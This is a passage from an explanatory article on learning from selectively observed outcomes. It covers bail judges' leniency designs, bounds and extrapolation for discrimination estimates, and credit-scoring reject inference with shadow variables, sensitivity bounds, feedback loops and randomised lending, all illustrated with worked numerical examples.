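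The formula therefore requires the gap between judges to be unrelated to the unrecorded part of the risk. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right if and only if this condition holds, and they call the assumptions needed for a single answer "overly strong". The condition will often fail in a bail court, because judges who release nearly all the safe-looking defendants can differ only over the others.

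Without it, random assignment still gives bounds on the risk. Of the lenient judge's 200 defendants, 45 missed court and 30 were jailed, so between 45 and 75 would have missed court if all 200 had been released, or 22.5% to 37.5%. The same calculation for the strict judge gives 14.5% to 49.5%. Both judges' defendants came from the same population, so its risk must lie in both ranges. Here the lenient judge's range falls entirely inside the strict judge's, so the bounds are 22.5% to 37.5%. If one judge releases more low-risk people and another releases more high-risk people, the overlap can be narrower than either range.

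To learn from a range, the model can choose the prediction that adds the fewest errors in the worst case. If the risk lies between 22.5% and 37.5%, predicting that these defendants will return to court is better throughout the range. If it lies between 40% and 70%, neither prediction is always better. Predicting that they will miss court would produce at most 20 more errors per 100 people than the opposite prediction, when the risk is 40%. Predicting that they will return could produce 40 more, when the risk is 70%, so the cautious choice is to predict that they will miss court. Chen and colleagues train their classifier on the same principle, giving more weight to people for whom a wrong prediction is worse.

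### Extrapolating to a judge who jails nobody

If a judge released every defendant, we could measure each group's average risk directly. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimate this average for white and Black defendants in New York. For each judge and each group, they calculate the release rate and the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then fit a curve relating these two rates across judges, separately for each group, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

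In the example with 200 defendants, missed court dates rise by 0.4 for each extra release. Releasing the 30 people the lenient judge jailed would therefore add an estimated 0.4 × 30 = 12 missed dates to that judge's 45, giving 57, or 28.5%, close to the true 30%. The estimate is a little low because those 30 people are all agitated, whereas only some of the extra people released were. The extrapolation is much more accurate than the training formula because it applies the slope only to the 15% of people whom the lenient judge jailed.

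Once a group's average risk is known, Bayes' rule gives the release rate for people who would have misbehaved:

P(T=1 | Y=1, A) = P(T=1 | A) × P(Y=1 | T=1, A) ÷ P(Y=1 | A)

The same calculation works for people who would not have misbehaved. The first three rows below are the economists' figures, and the last two follow from them.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
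| Missed court or new arrest, among those released | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated average risk | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Released, of those who would misbehave | 59% | 53% |
| Released, of those who would not | 86% | 82% |

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull define discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, whatever the reason for the difference. The average of the gaps in the last two rows, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, accounts for 4.7 percentage points of the raw 7.2-point difference in release rates. After adjusting for court and time, they attribute 4.2 points of a 6.8-point difference, or 62%, to discrimination.

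The result depends on the extrapolated risks. If the true average risk for Black defendants were 40%, the same calculation would give 5.9 points instead of 4.7, and if it were 48%, the calculation would give 2.7. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of misconduct because they partly reflect where police patrol. If police more readily arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the data overstate those defendants' misconduct, and the estimate of discrimination is probably too low.

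The economists apply the same definition to algorithms. They need each group's average chance of good behaviour and the covariance between good behaviour and the algorithm's advice to release. From each judge's released defendants, they estimate what share of the caseload was both well behaved and recommended for release, then extrapolate that share to a 100% release rate to get the covariance. In New York, a machine-learning algorithm discriminated against Black defendants by this measure even though its training data did not include race. Because the two groups' average risks differ, even a perfectly calibrated algorithm would usually fail this test, so the finding does not show that the predicted risks are wrong.

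### The best attainable fairness and accuracy

A court that learns its algorithm is unfair may want to know whether a better one exists. The same question matters in US employment law, where a hiring procedure with unequal effects is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discrimination. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes each algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and the unfairness gap between the groups. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of combinations of these three numbers for which no other algorithm can improve one number without making another worse.

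Hidden outcomes make both the existing algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain. Separate bounds on the two cannot be compared, because an assumption about jailed defendants that makes the existing algorithm look accurate also changes what other algorithms could achieve. The paper therefore tests whether any single set of missing outcomes, used for both, would put the existing algorithm on the frontier. If none would, it constructs one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

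A small example shows how that is possible. Each of two groups has 100 defendants with clean records and 100 who have often missed court. In each group, judges released 90 of those with clean records, and 9 missed court, so between 9 and 19 would have missed court if all 100 had been released. Judges released 60 of the others, and 30 missed court, so between 30 and 70 would have missed court if all 100 had been released. An algorithm that jails everyone with a clean record and releases everyone else cannot be on the frontier. Swapping the two decisions would jail the same number of people in each group and remove at least 22 errors per group, which is twice the smallest possible difference between the two totals (30 − 19 = 11).

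This result measures unfairness as the difference in how often each group receives a given decision, which can be calculated without outcomes. The result also doesn't require random assignment, although comparing judges could narrow the ranges. If the ranges overlapped, the swap might make matters worse, and we could not tell from the records whether it would. Assuming no unrecorded information and good overlap gives a single frontier, which the paper estimates with inverse-probability weighting.

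### Do judges differ only in leniency?

Courts rarely assign judges at random across a whole city. A judge who works nights in the Bronx sees different defendants from one who works weekday mornings in Manhattan, so researchers compare judges only within the same court and time period. They can then check whether defendants' ages, charges and criminal records are balanced across judges. Balance in these recorded features makes balance in unrecorded ones more plausible but does not prove it.

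The second requirement, that judges affect outcomes only through the decision, may also fail. Chen and colleagues assume it always holds because each defendant has a single fixed outcome under release. But defendants who post bail lose money if they miss court, unlike those released on a promise. If strict judges use bail more often, their released defendants may return to court more often for that reason.

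Small caseloads cause bias. If a judge has decided only 10 cases, a single release raises that judge's measured leniency by 10 percentage points, so a defendant's own case helps determine the measure used to predict whether that defendant is released. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that leaves out each defendant's own case and avoids this bias even with many judges.

Differences in skill are harder to correct for. Suppose the lenient judge in the 200-defendant example can't tell settled people from agitated ones and releases 85 of each. Then 51 miss court instead of 45, the slope rises to 0.55, and extrapolation puts the average risk at 34% instead of 28.5%. Differences in skill that are unrelated to leniency would roughly cancel out across many judges. But if lenient judges were generally worse at judging the risk of Black defendants in particular, the method would tend to overstate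 that risk and so understate discrimination.

Some differences in skill can be detected by comparing judges' release rates with their rates of missed court dates. If judges ranked defendants identically and differed only in how much risk they accepted, a judge who released more people would never have fewer missed court dates per 100 defendants seen, apart from chance. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists broke the equivalent rule, since those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Results that fit the rule would not prove equal skill, because a moderate difference, like the one in the last example, does not break it.

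Bounds can expose individual judges' errors without assuming that all judges are equally skilled. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that predicting who will miss court is difficult even for experienced judges. For example, a judge might jail 60 of 100 defendants with clean records and release 40, of whom 4 miss court. If a lenient colleague's cases show that at most 19 of 100 such defendants would miss court, then at most 15 of the 60 in jail, or 25%, would have done so. If the same judge releases defendants with bad records and half of them miss court, no private information can justify both choices, unless the judge has some aim besides preventing missed court dates. Ashesh Rambachan used such bounds from randomly assigned judges to estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about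 defendants' risk (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*).

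## Loan applications: estimating repayment for refused applicants

Bail researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones, but many lenders score every application with the same formula, called a scorecard, and refuse everyone on the wrong side of a cut-off. These lenders have no lenient loan officers whose approvals would show how such applicants repay. Credit analysts instead estimate how refused applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the training data, which is called *reject inference*. Here T = 1 means that the applicant received a loan, and Y = 1 means that they would default if given one.

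Analysts still disagree about whether estimating repayment for refused applicants works. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some think any benefit is pure chance, while others see it as good practice that can improve performance moderately. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the benefits questionable and advises caution.

### Imputing outcomes for the refused

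Suppose a model trained on past borrowers gives a 10% risk to 100 accepted applicants, 10 of whom defaulted, and to 100 refused ones. Four standard methods would treat the refused applicants like this:

| Method | Treatment of the 100 refused applicants | Defaults added |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Leave them out and count each accepted applicant twice | 10 |
| Fuzzy augmentation | Enter each one twice, as a default with weight 0.1 and a repayment with weight 0.9 | 10 |
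| Reclassification | Give each one the likelier outcome, which is repayment | 0 |
| Parcelling | Multiply the risk by a chosen factor, such as 1.5, and label that share as defaults at random | 15 |

Augmentation is inverse-probability weighting by score band, and fuzzy augmentation uses soft pseudo-labels, as the sepsis method does. Both assume that refused applicants default as often as accepted applicants with the same score. Parcelling allows a higher default rate for refused applicants, but the analyst has to supply the factor by which to raise it.

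Fuzzy augmentation can also have no effect on the model. As in the kidney study, a logistic regression's predictions already balance the outcomes it was trained on, so if the imputed outcomes are that regression's own predictions, refitting it on the enlarged data gives exactly the same coefficients.

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, impute outcomes only for refused applicants who resemble accepted ones. This avoids the most extreme extrapolation, but it leaves out the applicants the lender knows least about. They found that reject inference tends to involve a trade-off between AUC and measures of how well a model handles refused applicants.

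Even in favourable conditions, the gains are limited. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) simulated a lender whose decisions depended only on recorded features, and measured how much worse a model performed when trained on accepted applicants instead of on everyone's true outcomes. Labelling a selected portion of the refused applicants recovered a little over 22% of this lost performance.

### Replacing the known outcomes too

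*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two ways to build the training labels. Both start with m̂(X), the default risk estimated from funded loans.

Impute the refused only: label = T × Y + (1 − T) × m̂(X)

Replace every outcome: label = m̂(X)

Mixing real outcomes with estimates can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose everyone in two groups has a 10% risk of default, and a perfect model predicts 10% for all of them. Its average squared error is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 against real outcomes, which are 0 or 1, and zero against imputed outcomes of 10%. If the lender accepted 80% of one group and 40% of the other, and only the refused applicants' outcomes are imputed, the model's average error is 0.072 in the first group and 0.036 in the second, although it is equally good in both. Replacing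 the real outcomes with estimates as well makes the error zero in both groups.

The drawback is that this leaves no way to detect errors in m̂. If these applicants actually default 20% of the time but m̂ gives 10%, a model that also predicts 10% looks perfect. Real outcomes for the accepted applicants would have revealed the error.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still predict different risks for the same person. For example, one scorecard might use time at the current address and another time in the current job. If people in poor districts move house often but keep their jobs, the first scorecard will predict higher risks for them than the second.

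Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova search this set of models for the one with the smallest disparity between groups. They take the lender's existing model as a benchmark and solve

minimise |disparity(f)| subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + tolerance) × loss(benchmark)

Disparity can be the difference between two groups' average predicted risks, or the same difference among people who would default. The second measure requires outcomes for refused applicants, so the method weights each person by their estimated risk. An algorithm repeatedly refits a model to reduce disparity plus a penalty for excess loss, raising the penalty whenever the loss exceeds the limit. The result is a random mixture of at most two models, so two identical applicants could get different scores.

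Most fairness methods fix an acceptable disparity and look for the most accurate model that meets it. This search instead fixes an acceptable loss of accuracy, which a lender may find easier to specify. It also suits legal audits in lending and hiring, which check whether a less unequal alternative would perform as well.

The researchers tried the search on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. A loan counted as funded if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms, so the unfunded group includes people who turned the bank down, perhaps because they had a better offer. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded loans, which implies funding rates of about 41% for them and 46% for everyone else.

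Nobody knows how unfunded applicants would have repaid, so the researchers fitted models of funding and default to a fifth of the applications and used them to generate artificial decisions and outcomes for the test. On all applicants, the search reduced the disparity between regions and kept AUC close to the benchmark with both ways of building the labels. Both gave a better AUC than any model trained only on funded applicants, and only one of those models had a lower disparity. Evaluating on funded applicants alone understated every method's disparity.

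This is evidence that the search works when its assumptions hold, since the artificial decisions depended only on recorded features. It is weaker evidence about Australian borrowers, because the full data contain only about 67 real defaults, so the model that generated the "true" outcomes learned from about 13.

The same search can show whether a model already in use is unusually unequal. The researchers applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, using data from Broward County. They looked at simple models that used only age and prior offences and whose loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants.

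| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of these models, but none of them removed the gap in the last two rows. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, and the audit did not correct for that.

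### How much one bank's records leave open

All of this assumes that refused applicants default as often as accepted ones with the same features. Without that assumption, the data can leave a wide range of possible default rates. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications for consumer credit at a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) defaulted. If the bank had accepted everyone, the overall default rate would have been 1.7% (169 ÷ 9,780) if none of the 5,780 refused applicants had defaulted, and 60.8% if all of them had.

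Neither extreme is plausible. If refused applicants would default at between one and three times the rate of accepted applicants, the overall default rate lies between 4.2% and 9.2%. This range is much narrower, but it depends on the analyst's choice of one and three as the limits.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. Let δ(X) be the difference in risk between refused and accepted applicants with the same features:

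δ(X) = P(Y=1 | X, T=0) − P(Y=1 | X, T=1)

The risk for everyone with those features is then

P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, T=1) + P(T=0 | X) × δ(X)

The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on δ(X), and the formula converts them into limits on the risk. Setting both limits on δ(X) to zero assumes that there is no unrecorded information.

The marginal sensitivity model from the housing example limits how strongly unrecorded information could have influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues instead limit the difference in outcomes, because they think it is hard to reason about what influenced a loan officer, let alone what made an applicant accept or decline an offer. But a credit manager may well have a view on how much more often refused applicants would default.

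Outside data can also supply the limits. Suppose the lender can see whether each applicant, accepted or refused, defaulted on a credit card. The card and the loan had the same outcome for 94% of accepted applicants. Among refused applicants, 5% defaulted on the card. If the two outcomes agree equally often for refused applicants, 6 in every 100 would have a different outcome on the loan than on the card. Their loan default rate would be lowest, at 1%, if all 5 card defaulters repaid the loan and one other person defaulted. It would be highest, at 11%, if all 5 defaulted on the loan along with 6 others. However, refused applicants may manage their debts differently, in which case the 94% figure would not apply to them.

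Under the formula, the same assumption also gives a wider range of possible default rates for groups with lower acceptance rates. The German bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. Suppose 4.2% of accepted applicants defaulted in both groups, and refused applicants would default at between one and three times that rate. The overall default rate would then be between 4.2% and 7.3% for existing customers, and between 4.2% and 12.1% for new ones.

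In Australian lending data, Rambachan and colleagues found that changing the limits greatly altered which applicants counted as high-risk. In an analysis that ignored unrecorded information, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. The researchers suggest reporting the "breakdown" point, the size the hidden difference would need to reach for the accuracy gap to disappear, so that readers can judge whether that size is plausible.

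For the German bank, conclusions about individual features are very sensitive to assumptions about who was accepted. Among existing customers, nine scorecard coefficients were statistically significant in a model of accepted applicants. Bücker then allowed applicants who would repay to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as applicants with the same features who would default. Under that assumption, only one coefficient, for the lowest credit-bureau class, still had a clear sign at the 95% level.

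The best guide to a realistic multiplier is a lender that has granted loans without screening. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports on a German lender that did so for some applicants, who defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of normally accepted borrowers. If the same ratio held at Bücker's bank, the overall default rate would be about 7.2%, and refused applicants would default at 2.2 times the accepted rate. But the two lenders may well have had different customers and standards.

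### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable* offers a way to estimate the multiplier from the lender's own records. It is a feature Z that helps predict default but does not affect acceptance once we know the other features and whether the applicant would default:

P(T=1 | X, Y, Z) = P(T=1 | X, Y)

Its role is nearly the reverse of that of the extra variable in Heckman's selection model.

Suppose a lender has two types of applicant, 1,000 of each, who are alike in every other recorded feature. If they all received loans, 100 of the first type and 300 of the second would default. The lender has private information and accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both types.

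| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 720 | 560 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 20 | 60 |
| Default rate among the accepted | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| True default rate | 10% | 30% |

The analyst sees only the first three rows. Let u be the number of applicants that each accepted repayer represents, and v the number that each accepted defaulter represents. These are the same for both types because type does not affect acceptance directly. Each type has 1,000 applicants, so

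720u + 20v = 1,000

560u + 60v = 1,000

The solution is u = 1.25 and v = 5, so the 20 defaults represent 100 people and the 60 represent 300. These are the true numbers, even though the lender used unrecorded information.

The method needs the two types to have clearly different default rates. Suppose that 110 people of the second type would default instead of 300. The second equation becomes 712u + 22v = 1,000, which gives the same solution. But if chance produces 21 defaults of the second type instead of 22, the estimate for the first type rises from 100 defaulters to 182. With 23 defaults, it falls to 69. In the original example, one extra default of the second type would have changed the estimate only from 100 to 98. If the two types had identical default rates, the two equations would be the same and no amount of data would give an answer.

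Bücker shows that an earlier analysis of the German data, which he co-authored, relied on a weak shadow variable. It used months at the current address because that feature had the least significant effect on acceptance, but nobody had checked whether it predicted default. Its test statistic was 0.33, and Bücker looks for at least 10. Even a very weak shadow variable determines the answer if the sample is large enough, but 169 defaults are far too few. The earlier analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for applicants who would repay than for similar applicants who would default. Bücker's 95% range for this figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he warns that its coverage is unproven.

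None of the bank's other 12 features would have done better. The four features with no detectable direct effect on acceptance, including months at the address, were poor predictors of default. The only strong predictor, the credit-bureau score, also strongly affected acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to the American platform Lending Club, where all six features he examined affected acceptance.

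He proves that this is no coincidence. A lender that accepts people according to a score built to predict default will use every feature that improves the score, so each of those features affects acceptance. A feature that the scorecard uses only partly is no better. A feature could work if it predicts default in a way the scorecard cannot represent. For instance, if both very young and very old applicants default more often than others, a scorecard that adds a fixed number of points per year of age may give age no weight.

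### When the model decides whose outcomes come next

Lenders retrain their models on the loans they granted using those models. If a model underestimates the risk of some kind of applicant, the lender grants the loans, sees the defaults and learns from them, but if it overestimates the risk, the lender refuses the loans and doesn't find out whether they would have been repaid.

Suppose two groups both have a 5% risk of default, and a lender refuses any group whose observed default rate exceeds 10%. If 3 of a group's first 20 borrowers default, its observed rate is 15%, so the lender stops lending to it and gets no further repayment data to correct the estimate. The chance of 3 or more defaults among 20 borrowers is 7.5%. For a group with 200 borrowers, the chance of exceeding the same limit is about 0.1%. Small groups are therefore far more likely to be refused by chance.

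Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the resulting error can be as large as the model allows. In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the rest, and the model's only coefficient cannot be negative. Any positive coefficient raises the first group's score and lowers the other's. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best coefficient would be zero, and it would accept everybody. If the lender instead starts with any positive coefficient, it accepts only the 10%, sees them all repay and concludes that a value of 1 strongly predicts repayment. Retraining then pushes the coefficient to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing the other 90%.

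Applicants stay the same throughout that example, but models can also change the people they score, which is the subject of *performative prediction*. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) studies the effect of an extra credit inquiry, which counts against a borrower only on one side of a 14-day cut-off and lowers the score by five points on average. The lower score raised default over two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier black marks but had no effect on default among people with clean records. For people with earlier black marks, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. A scorer who aims for accurate forecasts would want to limit this effect, but one who aims only to separate defaulters from others would not, because the defaults that a low score causes make the score look better.

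If a lender could see everyone's outcomes, repeated retraining would, under certain conditions, settle on a *stable* model, meaning the best fit for the population it produces. Valdrighi and colleagues try to approximate that model using only accepted applicants' outcomes. They assume a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. If people with a score of 600 repay 80% of the time and the chance changes by at most 1 percentage point per 5 points of score, people with a score of 550 repay between 70% and 90% of the time. The method trains on real outcomes for accepted applicants and on a worst case within these bounds for refused applicants.

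In a simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the method came closer to the stable model than training only on accepted applicants, a doubly robust estimator or the expectation-maximisation method from the sepsis example. The doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because a strict cut-off leaves no overlap between accepted and refused applicants. But the researchers gave their method a limit on how quickly repayment could change with the score, which a lender cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In another experiment, they estimated this limit from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

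### Reject inference inside the loop

Reject inference might break the loop by bringing refused applicants back into the training data. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, tested this by simulating lenders that retrained their models over ten rounds. In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants would default. After ten rounds, training only on accepted applicants lowered the share of defaults in the training data to 17.1%. Simple extrapolation, which labels refused applicants with the model's own predictions, raised it to 26.8%. With fuzzy augmentation and a method called twins, the share stayed close to 22%.

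Across three datasets and two types of model, simple extrapolation always had the highest accuracy, although it used no true outcomes for refused applicants. A lender that saw everyone's true outcomes had lower accuracy than one that saw only accepted applicants' outcomes. Scarone attributes this to real outcomes being more varied and so harder to predict. The accuracy figures therefore seem to partly reflect how easy each strategy's labels are to predict, and labels assigned by a model are very easy to predict.

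Accounts of this work differ on recall, the share of positive cases that a model identifies. Bücker describes the study behind it, by Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, as finding that reject inference can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply. Scarone's summary instead reports that simple extrapolation had the highest recall, but that standard scores did not reveal a decline in the quality of refusals. The accounts may concern different methods, or count different outcomes as positive. For example, suppose 22 of 100 applicants would default. One model refuses 30 people, including 14 of the defaulters, and another refuses 5, including 4 defaulters. The second model is more accurate (81% against 76%), but its recall is lower if default counts as the positive outcome (18% against 64%) and higher if repayment does (99% against 79%).

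Scarone measures the quality of refusals directly, as the share of refused applicants who would default minus the share who would repay. This is easy to compute in a simulation, but to measure it, a real lender would have to lend to some of the people it normally refuses.

### Lending at random

As in the simulation that withheld a random share of blood-test alerts, a lender can approve a random 3% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and count each of them about 33 times. Both basic assumptions, no unrecorded information and overlap, then hold by design. The lender can lower the cost by approving fewer of the riskiest applicants, as long as it knows each person's chance of approval and never sets it to zero.

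If the German bank lent to 3% of its 5,780 refused applicants, it would make about 173 loans. If refused applicants default at twice the accepted rate, about 15 of these loans would default. The bank would then estimate the refused applicants' default rate at 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 13%, which would put the overall rate between 4.3% and 9.2%. The analyst got almost the same range by assuming a multiplier between one and three, but this range would come from repayment data, and more loans would narrow it.

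Scarone found that approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants is enough to show how far the training data have drifted. In one dataset, accepting every applicant lowered accuracy by only 1.5% and raised the quality of refusals by 16%. But accuracy is a poor measure of cost, because a lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

Choosing cases deliberately can be more efficient than sampling them at random. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) hid some known loan repayments, then revealed about 16% of them to measure how much this reduced uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Revealing the most informative cases removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing random ones removed 16%. But the calculation relies on an assumed limit on how much the odds of default differ between hidden and observed cases, and a random sample can test whether that limit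 is right.

The harms and benefits of random lending fall mostly on the groups that the lender usually refuses. New customers are 40% of the German bank's applicants but 63% of those it refused, so they would receive about 109 of the 173 loans. Most of these borrowers would gain access to credit and repay it. Those who default would be left with debts and worse credit records. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that the damage would be greatest for people who already had negative marks on their records, because a lower score makes them more likely to default again.

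These effects become more concentrated when the bank wants to learn about a small group. A group that makes up 5% of the refused applicants would receive about 9 of the 173 loans and probably have no more than one default, so the bank would learn almost nothing about its default rate. To estimate that rate as precisely as the overall one, the bank would have to lend to about 60% of the group's refused members. It could limit the harm by making these loans small and keeping any defaults off people's credit records. But small loans are easier to repay, so their default rate would probably understate the risk of larger ones.
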